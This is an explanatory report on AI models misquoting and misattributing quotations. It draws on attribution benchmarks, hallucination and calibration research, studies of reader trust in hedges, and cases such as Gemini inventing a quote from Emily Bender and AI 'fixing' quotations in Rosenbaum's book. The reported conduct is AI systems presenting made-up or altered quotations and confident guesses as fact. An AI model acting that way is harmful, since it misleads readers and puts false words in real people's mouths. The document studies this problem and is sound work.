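Commercial models have memorised whole books too. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues report tests from August and September 2025 on 13 books published before 2021. They recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They ran the models under different settings, so the figures can't be used to rank them, and GPT-4.1 scored low partly because it refused to continue after the first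 chapter. Claude also produced more than 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. Most other tests recovered 10% of a book or less.

The failures in this study are at least as relevant to quotation as the successes. Ahmed and colleagues counted only long runs of nearly exact text, and GPT-4.1 scored zero on *A Game of Thrones*. It still wrote fluent pages with the right characters in the right scene. GPT-4.1 wrote "A shadow emerged from the trees" where George R. R. Martin has "A shadow emerged from the dark of the wood". It also had a young knight whisper "For the Watch" in a passage that isn't in the book. A reader who remembered the scene but not the wording could easily accept all of this as Martin's, and nothing in the prose shows where the model stops reciting.

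### Naming the speaker

Identifying who said a line requires a different kind of memory, since the user has already supplied the words. *Bad Readers*, an essay in The New York Review of Books, describes how chatbots wrongly attributed a line from Richard Powers's *Playground*, then a new novel, to three other real books. In the line, a character complains about "an artificial nanny app". A social media user reported that ChatGPT had traced it to *The Circle* by Dave Eggers. When the essayist asked ChatGPT, it named *Annie Bot* by Sierra Greer and added a paragraph on how well the line suited that novel's themes. Google's Gemini answered that the line was "likely" from *The Expanse* by James S. A. Corey.

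ChatGPT also credited Frederick Law Olmsted, the designer of Central Park, with a remark about planting "avenues of oaks". The speaker was John J. Carty, the chief engineer of AT&T, describing his plans for the telephone network. Olmsted is a sensible guess from the content, but a model can present such a guess as if it were a memory. A day after the first test, ChatGPT did better with the Powers line, saying that it couldn't locate the quotation in a specific novel and suggesting two works with similar themes.

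In *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*, Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on 11 models. Their benchmark, AttriBench, has two sets of quotations, each quotation between 5 and 30 words long. The first set contains 7,964 quotations from 2,968 people, divided equally among Black women, Black men, White women and White men. The second contains 7,656 quotations from 3,324 people, divided equally among Asian, Black, Latino and White authors. Within each set, they matched the groups for fame, measured by the number of Google results for each person's name.

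The models received each quotation with one of two prompts and had no search tool. The direct prompt was a request for the author. The indirect prompt was a request for a brief summary of the quotation's context and did not mention an author.

With the direct prompt, even the strong models GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 named the right author for only about 25–27% of the first set and 21–23% of the second. Six other models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 4 Maverick, scored below 10% on both sets, and one of them, GPT-OSS-120B, scored below 2%. Accuracy rose steadily with the author's fame.

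GPT-5.1 named the right author for about a quarter of the first set, the wrong person for about 60%, and nobody for about 13%. A model with the same accuracy would still be trustworthy if it named nobody for the rest. The table combines Berman and colleagues' accuracy and omission rates for two models on that set.

| Model and prompt | Right name | Wrong name | No name | Share of names given that were right |
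|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, direct | 26.7% | 60% | 13% | 31% |
| GPT-5.1, indirect | 13.0% | 29% | 58% | 31% |
| Kimi K2.5, direct | 22.5% | 67% | 11% | 25% |
| Kimi K2.5, indirect | 16.4% | 49% | 34% | 25% |

If the models had left names out mainly when they were unsure, the names they gave in response to the indirect prompt should have been right more often. The share of correct names hardly changed for either model. A model may omit a name simply because the prompt didn't ask for one, and a name in a summary may not be the supposed author's, so this isn't a clean test of self-knowledge. Still, these models' omissions don't seem to reflect a reliable sense of when they are wrong.

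The models also left out names they could supply. GPT-5.1 identified the novelist Alice Walker as the author of one quotation when asked directly, but gave no name when asked for the quotation's context. Berman and colleagues call this suppression, and its rate varied by race and gender. When asked for context, GPT-5.1 named nobody for 47% of the quotations from White men and 64% of those from Black women. All 11 models omitted names least often for White men, and the omission rate was on average 15 percentage points higher for Black women.

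Accuracy varied in the same way. With the direct prompt, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were about 10 percentage points more accurate for White men than for any other group in the first set. In the second set, nine of the 11 models were at least twice as accurate for White authors as for Latino or Asian authors.

Fame doesn't easily explain these gaps. Google results are a crude measure of fame, but Berman and colleagues got similar rankings by counting the quoted authors' names in Dolma, a large public collection of training text. They also searched for 3,188 of the quotations together with their authors' names and found similar numbers of pages for each group. So a policy of dropping doubtful names would probably take more credit from some groups than from others, even among equally famous people.

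Supplying the source removed most of the errors. In another version of the test, the prompt included five quotations with their authors, among them the quotation in question. With the direct prompt, the models named the right person almost every time. With the indirect prompt, GPT-5.1 still failed about 4% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 1%, and GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Maverick about a fifth of the time. The gaps between groups shrank but did not disappear.

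AttriBench probably understates how well models would do in ordinary use. Berman and colleagues turned reasoning off wherever they could and set it to the minimum for GPT-OSS-120B, so the models had little chance to revise a guess. To match the groups for fame, they also had to include many people whom users seldom ask about. When they searched for each quotation together with its author's name, the typical quotation appeared on only 30 to 36 pages. Newer models may also do better.

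The answer key comes from a web collection of 500,000 quotations, a type of source prone to misattributions. Berman and colleagues discarded quotations that the collection listed under several authors, then checked 200 of the rest by hand and found two wrong. A widespread misattribution could pass such a check, but errors in the key are unlikely to account for much of a 60% error rate.

### Why a model guesses

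Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, put much of the blame for hallucination on how developers grade models. Most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A model that is 20% sure of an answer can expect 0.2 points from guessing and none from admitting doubt. Guessing scores better on average whenever the model has any chance of being right. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but could still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contained invented facts.

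OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the company's summary of this research, compares two of its small models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Declined to answer | 52% | 1% |

o4-mini scores two points higher than the more cautious model if only right answers count, but it made almost three times as many errors. The more cautious model answered 48% of the questions and abstained on the rest, and fewer than half of its answers were right.

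Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model in each question how many points it will lose for a wrong answer. If a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, a model should answer only if its chance of being right is above *t*. When a wrong answer loses 4 points, *t* is 0.8, which matches the earlier threshold for choosing between a quotation and silence. A quotation test that counted only exact matches would have the usual flaw that a model could raise its score by always offering some words in quotation marks.

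Grading helps explain why models don't admit doubt, but they also have to get the false sentences from somewhere. Kalai and colleagues trace these to the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. They compare writing true statements with the task of sorting a mixture, half of it true statements and half random plausible errors, using the model's own probabilities to do the sorting. They prove that

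error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − *V*/*E* − *δ*

Here *V* is the number of valid statements, *E* is the number of plausible errors, and *δ* measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are. A model is well calibrated if, for example, statements it gives an 80% chance of being true are true about 80% of the time. Kalai and colleagues argue that *δ* is usually small after this stage.

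A quotation has one right wording and a great many plausible wrong ones, so *V*/*E* is tiny. If a model can't tell the right wording from the others, it will sort them no better than chance. The formula then gives an error rate close to 100% for writing such quotations.

One consequence is that models should make errors on facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, a model right after this stage should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish one-off details, on which errors are unavoidable, from regular features such as grammar.

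Many spoken remarks are recorded only once, such as a senator's sentence in a local report. Later training can teach a model to answer "I don't know" rather than give a false quotation, but the model has to recognise when that is the right answer.

### Whether confidence tracks correctness

Asking a model how sure it is, the simplest way to find out, can produce highly overconfident answers from weak models. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) covers several models that got 16–29% of the questions right on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with ten options. Their average stated confidence was 60–78 percentage points higher than their accuracy and 25–60 points higher than the average probability they had assigned to their answers. The probabilities were therefore closer to their actual accuracy. Overconfidence varied by task, and stronger models may judge themselves better.

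A model's stated confidence and internal probability can also change differently during a conversation. In a test from *Not One Belief* (2026), a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered trivia questions and then received a follow-up message. For 172 of the 200 questions, the probability of its answer rose while its stated confidence stayed the same or, in 51 cases, fell. The two measures also disagreed in other models, though in different patterns. So when a user presses a model about a quotation, its stated confidence may not change in line with its internal probability.

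Internal signals are not always better than stated confidence. *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026) compares the two in machine translation. Stated confidence usually missed fewer errors. It gave more false alarms with the model Aya23, but about the same number with Llama 3 70B.

Some evidence suggests that stated confidence reflects a real self-assessment. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026) describes experiments that altered or blocked parts of the internal activity of three models, including Google's Gemma 3 27B, to find where their confidence ratings came from. It concludes that the models form a judgement while they answer, store it just after the answer, and retrieve it when asked how sure they are. This stored judgement explained much of the stated confidence that word probabilities did not. A model could therefore produce a fluent sentence and still register some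 doubt about it.

Even a sound confidence judgement may be too coarse to use for quotations. The translation models could give any number from 0 to 1 but used only multiples of 0.1. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) offered models ten labels, the highest of which, "Almost certain", covers everything from 90% to 100%. The earlier rule for quoting from memory required 92% confidence in an ordinary answer and 99.6% in a court filing. Both thresholds fall within "Almost certain", so that label doesn't give enough information to apply the rule.

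Researchers have also tried to read a model's internal activity instead of asking it questions. In an early example, *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) trained simple classifiers on the activity inside LLaMA 7B as it processed true and false answers to questions from TruthfulQA. This 2021 benchmark has 817 questions that invite popular false answers, including 16 about misquotations. The best classifier told true answers from false ones 83.3% of the time. By their measure, such classifiers' accuracy was about 40 percentage points higher than the rate at which the model gave true answers. That comparison favors the classifiers, because they would be right half the time by guessing.

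They then shifted the model's activity in the direction that the classifiers associated with truth. In a related model, Alpaca, this raised the share of truthful answers from 32.5% to 65.1%. The result suggests that a model can hold information that it doesn't use in its answers. But the 16 misquotation questions make up less than 2% of the benchmark, so the overall score is weak evidence about quotations.

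The closest work to a detector of recall is by Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025), in *Guess or Recall?*. They studied Pythia's attention weights, which are numbers that show how strongly the model links each token to earlier ones. They trained classifiers on these weights to separate three kinds of 64-token passages from Pythia's training data:

- **Recalled:** the model reproduces the second half exactly and could not have predicted most of it from the first.
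- **Guessed:** the model reproduces the second half exactly, but at least half of it is predictable from the first.
- **Not memorised:** the model does not reproduce the second half.

The classifiers' F1 score, which combines how many cases a classifier finds with how many false alarms it raises, was at least 89% for every kind. The lowest score was 64.7% with Prashanth and colleagues' earlier categories of recitation, reconstruction and recollection. Dentan and colleagues concluded that recollection of rare text is not a separate process, and that most such passages belong with either the recalled or the guessed ones. Some of what looked like memory of rare text may therefore have been good prediction.

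This shows that recall leaves traces inside at least one family of models. It doesn't show that the model can use those traces, because separate classifiers detected them. The classifiers also processed only genuine passages, in equal numbers of each kind, whereas a model answering questions about quotations would sometimes be processing a sentence it had just made up. Pythia is small and old by current standards.

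An easier check is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. A model that words a quotation differently each time is almost certainly reconstructing it, though one that repeats the same words may be reciting from memory.

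But none of these signals would expose a famous misquotation that the model recites perfectly, such as "Nice guys finish last". To catch the error, the model needs separate information about the quotation, such as Keyes's finding that the press shortened it.

### What nobody has measured

No published study appears to measure how well a model's confidence predicts whether it has the exact wording of a quotation right. AttriBench tests whether models can name the speaker of a quotation they are given. Most studies of confidence use questions with short answers, for which wording hardly matters. *LoVeC* (2025) comes closer, since it has a model rate every sentence of a long answer from 0 to 10. But the ratings are for factual correctness, and a sentence can contain a misquotation even if its other facts are right.

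Researchers have measured how accurately models quote without also measuring how confident the models are in the wording. In *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026), models read interview transcripts and listed parents' concerns, each with a supporting quotation. DeepSeek-V3.2 copied 95.0% of its quotations exactly, but GPT-5.4 copied only 46.9%, or 59.4% ignoring punctuation. The models were told to give the concerns in the parents' own words but not explicitly told that the quotations had to be exact, and the test used only ten interviews. The study still shows that a program can easily check wording once it has the source text. Researchers still need to have a model quote from memory and compare the result with what it claimed about its own accuracy.

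A good test would use remarks with a recording, an official transcript or a standard edition, and they should range from lines that appear on thousands of web pages to remarks that appear on one. The model would write each quotation without a search tool and rate its confidence in the speaker and the wording separately. It should also be able to paraphrase or decline without penalty. Researchers could then compare its ratings with the probability of the words, with the agreement between repeated attempts and, in open models, with classifiers like Dentan and colleagues'.

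The test would have to be large because the useful thresholds are high. To be about 95% sure that a model's error rate is below 0.4%, as the court-filing example requires, researchers would need to check roughly 750 quotations from its highest confidence level and find no errors. A 92% threshold is easier to check, since with 400 quotations the measured accuracy would usually fall within about three percentage points of the true figure.

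The test should also include famous misquotations and requests for quotations that don't exist. The misquotations would probably be the most informative. If a model were as confident that Churchill said "blood, sweat and tears" as it is about lines he really said, raising the threshold would remove good quotations along with bad ones. That would strengthen the case for exempting only lines that somebody has checked.

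## What readers do with quotations, and how false ones spread

A model that judged its own memory perfectly could still mislead people, because readers may miss its stated doubts, ignore them or drop them when they repeat the quotation. The strict rule is based on the assumption that readers expect exact words inside quotation marks, while quoting with a label works only if they heed the label. The case for leaving out a doubtful quotation is strongest if false quotations spread once they are in print.

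### What quotation marks add

Quotations make a text more convincing. In a 1998 experiment, the media researcher S. Shyam Sundar had 48 people read six online news stories, three with quotations from sources and three without. They rated the stories with quotations as more credible and better in quality than the same stories without them.

Readers also seem to treat the wording of a quotation as worth remembering. Anita Eerland, Jan Engelen and Rolf Zwaan reported in 2013 that people remembered a sentence's exact words better when they read it as direct speech than as indirect speech. They found no sign that direct speech made the scene more vivid.

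Neither experiment asked readers whether they would feel deceived by an altered quotation, so the strict rule's premise depends more on how people react to cases like Maureen Dowd's than on laboratory evidence. But the results suggest that an invented quotation does some harm that an invented paraphrase doesn't, because the quoted form makes it more believable and readers are more likely to remember the false wording. This harm has to be weighed against the fact that a quotation is easier to check.

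### Whether people act on a hedge

Kim and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, tested whether hedges from a language model change what people do with its answers. They had 404 people answer eight yes/no medical questions in September 2023. Some had no help from AI. The rest saw answers taken from Microsoft's Copilot, four right and four wrong, with links to sources. One of these groups saw no hedges. In a second group, some answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and in a third, some began with an impersonal one, such as "It's unclear, but it seems like". Everyone could search the web.

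| Group | Correct on questions the AI got right | Correct on questions the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI without hedges | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| AI with some first-person hedges | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| AI with some impersonal hedges | 88.7% | 40.1% |

The first-person hedges helped people resist wrong answers without making them reject right ones. But on the questions the AI got wrong, people who saw the hedges still did much worse than people who had no AI. One reason is that people are less likely to look further once they have an answer. People without the AI drew on their own internet searches for about 93% of their answers, compared with 19% for people who saw the AI's answers without hedges.

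These figures allow a rough check on the earlier example of an ordinary answer, which put the harm from a wrong quotation at 4 without a label and 1.5 with one, and so assumed that the label prevents a little over 60% of the harm. On the questions the AI got wrong, people without it were wrong 35% of the time and people who saw its unhedged answers were wrong 67% of the time, a difference of about 32 percentage points. When a wrong answer began with a first-person hedge, people were wrong 48% of the time, about 13 points above the level without AI. The hedge therefore prevented about 60% of the added error, close to what the example assumed.

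Impersonal hedges prevented a little under half. At that rate, a labelled quotation would be the best choice only when the model's confidence was between about 90% and 95%, instead of between 87.5% and 96%. The difference between the two phrasings could easily be chance, since the calculation depends on four questions. Those questions also had yes-or-no medical answers, so the results may not apply to quotations. Still, they give some support to writing "I think it was Churchill" instead of "it is unclear who said this".

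First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system. They rated their willingness to rely on it at 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 without hedges. One participant called it "very non-committal". A company that judges its models by how much people like using them therefore has a reason to remove hedges that help people avoid mistakes.

People's accounts of how they check answers are also unreliable. Kim and colleagues' participants said they had used the linked sources on roughly two-thirds of the questions, but they clicked a link on only about a third. Some may have counted reading the list of links as using the sources. If a model's answer includes "check this before you print it", many people who believe they have checked may have looked only at the title of a page.

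Newer experiments suggest that the form of the warning matters and that more detail can backfire. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with fixed answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw a single score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading behind individual words, with darker shading for words the model had given a lower probability.

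Shading individual words made people agree with the AI more often. Scores for reasoning steps made people less likely to search the web or check the links, apparently because they relied on the scores instead. None of the displays reliably made people's answers more accurate. Villavicencio and colleagues used a different method to estimate uncertainty at each level, so the shading and the scores differed in method as well as in detail.

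The experiment suggests a problem with an obvious design for quotations, in which a chatbot prints a line from memory and shades the words it might have wrong. Readers could then assume the unshaded words had been checked. A sentence such as "I may have a word wrong" might avoid this, but the experiment did not test caveats written as sentences.

People are slightly more confident in their own decisions when an AI system is more certain. In an experiment with about 200 people, reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants rated their confidence at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and between 5.5 and 5.7 when it was low. Whether the AI's advice was correct had a smaller effect.

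Even readers who heed every hedge depend on models to hedge the answers that are likely to be wrong. According to *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones when they weren't asked to state their confidence. Someone who checked only the hedged answers would therefore miss three-quarters of the errors. Unhedged answers were wrong less often than hedged ones (40.2% compared with 64.0%), but still too often for the absence of a hedge to be reassuring.

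The models did no better with questions that left out who or what the user meant, stating an assumption or noting the missing context in only 27 of 471 attempted answers. Many requests for quotations leave out similar details. Someone who asks for "that Churchill line about optimists" hasn't said which line, and a model that picks one should say so.

*U-Lens* (2026) points out that most of this research tests separate cues at specific points. A long answer about a politician might contain six quotations, two of them hedged, and the reader has to keep track of which two.

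### Whether the hedge survives

Participants in Kim and colleagues' study answered while the hedge was still on the screen. Someone who finds a quotation in a chatbot's answer may use it in a talk a month later, when they can remember the quotation more easily than the warning that came with it.

Psychologists have studied a similar problem since 1951, when Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss had students read articles credited to either a trustworthy or an untrustworthy source. One article, on atomic submarines, was credited to either the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Right afterwards, the articles credited to trustworthy sources had changed more minds. Four weeks later, that advantage was gone. Most students could still name the source, but they no longer seemed to connect it with what they believed.

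Psychologists call the delayed rise in persuasion the sleeper effect. Later attempts to reproduce it had mixed results. In 2004 Tarcan Kumkale and Dolores Albarracín pooled the studies and found that the effect appears under certain conditions. It was stronger when both the message and the reason to doubt it made a strong first impression, and when people read the message before learning the reason to doubt it.

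If the same holds for quotations, a model should state any doubt before the quotation. "I'm not certain of the wording, but Moltke wrote something like this" is safer than a quotation with a caveat at the end. People who copy text can also easily leave out a caveat in the next sentence, as happened with Evelyn Beatrice Hall's line about Voltaire.

Evidence from journalism is slightly more encouraging. In 2014 Petroc Sumner and colleagues compared 462 press releases about health research from British universities with the original papers and the resulting news stories. When a press release exaggerated a causal claim, 81% of the news stories did too, compared with 18% when the release did not exaggerate. The study was observational, but it suggests that writers mostly state claims as strongly as their source does. A hedge inside the sentence they are working from therefore has a fair chance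 of surviving the first retelling. If a writer drops the hedge, people who work only from that version won't know it was there.

### How the words change

Matthew Simmons, Lada Adamic and Eytan Adar (2011) followed quoted text as it passed between websites and found that it often changed, even though copying and pasting should preserve it perfectly. The chance of a change depended on the authority of the site being copied and on the type of site doing the copying. The pattern in which new variants appeared suggests that people were copying other people's copies rather than all copying the same original.

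People who copy quotations are more likely to change some words than others. Sébastien Lerique and Camille Roth (2018) examined cases in which a blog or news site had replaced one word in a quotation with another. The replaced words tended to be ones that people find hard to recall from lists in memory experiments, and the new words were easier to recall. Each writer may change only one word, but the changes tend to go in the same direction, so a quotation becomes easier to remember as it becomes less accurate.

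A language model rebuilding a sentence from its gist probably also shifts it toward common words and patterns, because those have the highest probability. Its version may therefore sound more like a famous quotation than the original does.

Larger changes can turn a long passage into a slogan. People credit the anarchist Emma Goldman with the line "If I can't dance I don't want to be in your revolution". A commenter on Robin (2013), *The Wrongly Attributed Statement (WAS)*, writes that a T-shirt designer created it from Goldman's account of a young man telling her that an agitator should not dance so recklessly. She replied at length that the cause should not demand "the denial of life and joy". The slogan keeps her point but, as with Durocher, loses the incident that prompted it.

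A writer in the middle of a chain of borrowings can also drop the quotation marks. In another comment on Robin's post, the novelist Francis Spufford traces a line that people credit to Samuel Taylor Coleridge, "Imagination is the power to disimprison the soul of fact". Wordsworth called belief "the soul of fact" in a poem of 1837. Thomas Carlyle borrowed the phrase in 1867 to define art, adding the word "disimprisoned". In 1949 the critic Basil Willey applied the combined phrase to the imagination, without quotation marks or a footnote, in a book with Coleridge's name in its title. Spufford supposes that a reader remembered the name on the cover and attributed the sentence to Coleridge.

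Willey's sentence was a paraphrase that sounded like a quotation, so it is a good example of why a paraphrase should use plain words.

But a neat sentence can be genuine. The Imperial War Museum displays "Only the dead have seen the end of war" as Plato's. Robin had checked its origin and correctly noted that the philosopher George Santayana wrote it. By the time he wrote the post, he remembered Santayana as having said only something similar, and a reader had to correct him.

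### Why famous people get the credit

Garson O'Toole, who runs Quote Investigator, sorts misattributions by how they come about. MEL Magazine's *Shit Famous People Didn't Actually Say* lists his main mechanisms. People may credit a line to someone who knew the real author or had a similar name. A screenwriter may invent a line for a historical character, and people then credit the real person. In what O'Toole calls capture, a well-known person repeats an existing line and gets the credit. He also lists outright fabrication, deliberate or accidental.

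A host is someone so famous that people credit them with sayings that have no known author. Abraham Lincoln, Albert Einstein and Mark Twain are popular hosts. The choice depends partly on the country. A commenter on Robin's post observed that the British credit Churchill or Disraeli with some lines that Americans credit to Twain.

A famous person can displace a quotation's real author. The historian Laurel Thatcher Ulrich wrote "Well-behaved women seldom make history" in an academic journal in 1976, when she was observing that historians had neglected ordinary women. A book published in 2002 credited the line to Marilyn Monroe, who had died 14 years before Ulrich wrote it. O'Toole attributes the mistake to how well the line suited the popular idea of Monroe's character. Under Monroe's name, the same words read as encouragement to misbehave, which was not Ulrich's point.

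Well-staffed organisations also repeat misattributed quotations. In 2017 the Republican National Committee marked Lincoln's birthday by crediting him with a saying about "the life in your years". O'Toole traced it to 1947 and a book about ageing by the physician Edward Stieglitz, although a copywriter promoting the book may have written it.

A language model trained on these pages learns the host's name along with the line. It can also make the same kind of match by itself, as ChatGPT apparently did when it attributed the telephone engineer's remark about avenues of oaks to a landscape designer. The most useful check is finding where and when the line first appeared, which would rule out Monroe. How well the line suits the speaker is poor evidence, because a good fit is what attracts misattributions.

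### *The Future of Truth*

In May 2026 Steven Rosenbaum, who runs the non-profit Sustainable Media Center, published a book about AI and truth that contained quotations AI had made up. Ben Mullin, a *New York Times* reporter, first asked him for the source of one quotation, which the book credited to an anonymous researcher at DARPA, the US military's research agency. The Miami Herald's *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up*, a reprint of the *Times* report, describes more than half a dozen false or misattributed quotations in the sections the newspaper reviewed. Rosenbaum later counted 26 faulty quotations.

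Four of the people quoted told the *Times* what was wrong, and the errors called for three different repairs.

| Person | What the book printed | What the person said about it | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kara Swisher, technology journalist | A passage comparing a language model to a mirror | She "never said that" | Delete it |
| Lisa Feldman Barrett, psychologist | "Emotions aren't just reactions to truth", credited to her book *How Emotions Are Made* | It isn't in the book, and it is wrong | Delete it |
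| Meredith Broussard, professor at New York University | Her real words, credited to her book *Artificial Unintelligence* | She said them in a 2023 interview on the radio programme *Marketplace Tech* | Correct the source |
| Lee McIntyre, research fellow at Boston University | A real phrase, followed by "not to misinform, but to displace truth as a societal value" | The second part fits his work, but he never said it verbatim | Paraphrase the second part |

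Only McIntyre's quotation would have been acceptable as a paraphrase. He said that somebody could describe his work that way "without the quotation marks". Barrett would have objected to a paraphrase just as strongly, because in her view emotions are not reactions, and she tends to avoid the word "truth". The quotation falsely attributed to her sounds like popular psychology and would probably convince most readers who don't know her work.

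Checking only whether Broussard had said the words would have missed the error, because she had said them, but not in the book. A reader who looked for them there might have wrongly concluded that the quotation was fabricated. In June she returned to *Marketplace Tech* to discuss the incident, according to FeedBagel's *Book on AI's distortion of reality caught using AI to fabricate quotes*.

Rosenbaum (2026), in *I wrote The Future of Truth*, says he used ChatGPT and Claude to organise research, summarise documents and refine language, and had disclosed this in the acknowledgements. He has not published the prompts. By his account, the AI "fixed" some quotations during editing, so some of the errors may have begun as accurate quotations.

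Five rounds of editing, with over 4,000 tracked changes, did not remove all the errors. The book's editors and proofreaders questioned citations, and Rosenbaum says that some AI errors were easy to catch, such as dead links, false reference numbers and quotations without a source. The ones that "read cleanly" survived. This kind of editing leaves plausible errors in place, so another round might not have helped much. Somebody had to compare each quotation with its source after the last use of an AI tool, because a later edit could change words already checked.

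In the same essay, Rosenbaum asked ChatGPT to clarify OpenAI's position on truth and printed its reply as a quotation from "ChatGPT, OpenAI". Even if the quotation is exact, a chatbot's answer isn't a company statement, and a reader could easily repeat it as OpenAI's view.

### Other routes into print

Language models can invent quotations that nobody asked for. In February 2024 Biharprabha, a news site in the Indian city of Patna, published an article about Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3. The article quoted Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, criticising the company. According to The Quint's *AI Invents Quote From Real Person in Article by Bihar News Site*, the site's co-founder said they had prompted Google's Gemini to write a story about the chatbot's latest blunder. Gemini made up the quotation because news stories usually contain a comment from an expert.

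Bender had no record of speaking to the site. She found the article because she periodically searches news aggregators for her name. She said the quotation did not sound like her, though she could see how someone might think it did. Nobody at the site seems to have asked where it came from, and an email to Bender would have exposed it. The site removed the quotation and added a retraction after she complained.

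A developer's rule that applied only when a user requested a quotation would not have covered this case. A model should apply the same standard to anything it writes that usually contains quotations, including news reports, press releases and book chapters. If it has no real comment from an expert, it can leave a marked gap for the user to fill.

A summary can also become a quotation by accident. *AI journalism mistakes* (Tobitt, 2026), a list of cases kept by the trade publication Press Gazette, includes a *New York Times* article that quoted Pierre Poilievre, the Canadian opposition leader, using words he had not said. The words came from an AI-generated summary of his views. Vandermeersch described making much the same mistake with his summaries. Because a politician's views are public, the summary could have been fair, which would make the error easy to miss. The newspaper had not checked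 the wording against a speech or transcript.

In another case, in 2024, CJ Baker, a reporter at the *Powell Tribune* in Wyoming, noticed that quotations from the state's governor and a local prosecutor in a competing newspaper, the *Cody Enterprise*, seemed slightly off. Fortune (2024) reported that a journalist at the *Enterprise* had been using generative AI to help write stories. The paper's publisher and editor apologised. Baker could spot the problem because he knew how local officials talk, but most people reading a quotation from a stranger have nothing to compare it with.

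Some false quotations are attributed to people who don't exist. Richman (2026), in Techdirt's *‘News’ Site Keeps Hallucinating EFF Staffers*, lists five supposed experts from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, whom a site called News-USA Today had quoted within two months. The foundation employed none of them. The harm falls on the organisation, which appears to hold whatever opinion the invented person expresses. There is no real employee who might get an alert for their name and complain, so the organisation has to find the false quotation itself. A rule against inventing words only for real, named people wouldn't stop a model from doing this.

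### How often it happens, and whether false quotations come back

These cases prove that invented quotations get past editors and appear under real people's names. We can't tell from them how often this happens, because nobody knows how many accurate quotations writers have obtained from the same tools, or how many false ones have gone unnoticed. Emily Bell, writing in CJR, calls false quotations and citations "a growing menace". She may be right, but the number of known cases would also rise if more people looked for them.

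The known cases are not a fair sample. Bender searches for her own name, and a reporter contacted Swisher and Barrett. Many misquoted people get no such warning, so the true number of cases must be higher than the known number, though nobody can say by how much.

In 2023 the technology site CNET corrected 41 of 77 stories it had produced with AI, according to The Quint. That figure covers corrections of every kind, so it is weak evidence about quotations, and the models behind those stories are now very old.

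People often worry that a model will invent a quotation, a website will print it, and a later model will learn it from the website or find it by searching. Each step is plausible, but none of these cases shows an invented quotation passing from one model to a later one. To demonstrate this, a researcher would need a line that nobody had used before a known date of invention, and would have to show that a later model produced it because of the published copy.

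A false quotation usually needs more exposure to reach a model's answers through training than through search. A model usually has to be trained on a passage many times before it can recite it, as the experiments on Pythia showed. One article on Biharprabha would probably not be enough, but a line that thousands of people shared under Lincoln's name could be. A model with a search tool might need only one page, if the search engine ranks it highly. The Quint counted 942 websites with links to Biharprabha, and search engines commonly treat links as a sign of authority. If Bender had not found the article, someone who later asked a chatbot for her opinion of BlenderBot could have received the false quotation with a real link to the article.

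## Whether looking up the source settles the matter

People would have much less to argue about over quoting from memory if a chatbot could always find the original source before answering. Even the strict rule lets a model quote a document that a search tool has fetched. Many chatbots can now search the web, and software can guarantee that they copy a passage exactly. But the passage may be wrong or misleading, and many remarks have no good source.

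### How software can guarantee an exact copy

A model given a document still writes one token at a time, so it can change the words as it copies them. In May 2025 BBC journalists asked Perplexity, an AI search service, why refuse collectors in Birmingham had gone on strike. Its answer, which appears in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, contained three false quotations. In the BBC article that Perplexity cited, a union leader complained of "savage pay cuts" with "no mitigation". Perplexity changed this to "drastic pay reductions" without "any compensation". The other two quotations seem to have been entirely made up.

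A system can catch errors like these in five steps:

1. It fetches a document and stores the text.
2. The model writes its answer, marking each passage that it presents as a quotation and naming the document.
3. A separate program searches the stored text for each marked passage, character by character.
4. If the passage is there, the program keeps the quotation marks. To be safer, it can paste in the document's own text.
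5. If the passage isn't there, the program removes the quotation marks and checks whether the document supports what is left.

The check in the last step matters because removing quotation marks doesn't fix every misquotation. Perplexity's version of the union leader's complaint would become a fair paraphrase, but the two invented quotations would still be invented, like the paraphrases the Delaware lawyer left in his corrected brief. The system should delete those two quotations.

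The program also has to ignore some differences, since web pages vary in their spacing and the shape of their quotation marks. But if it ignores too many, it will accept misquotations. A program that ignored capitals and full stops would accept "Nice guys finish last" as an exact copy of "Nice guys. Finish last." in Durocher's autobiography.

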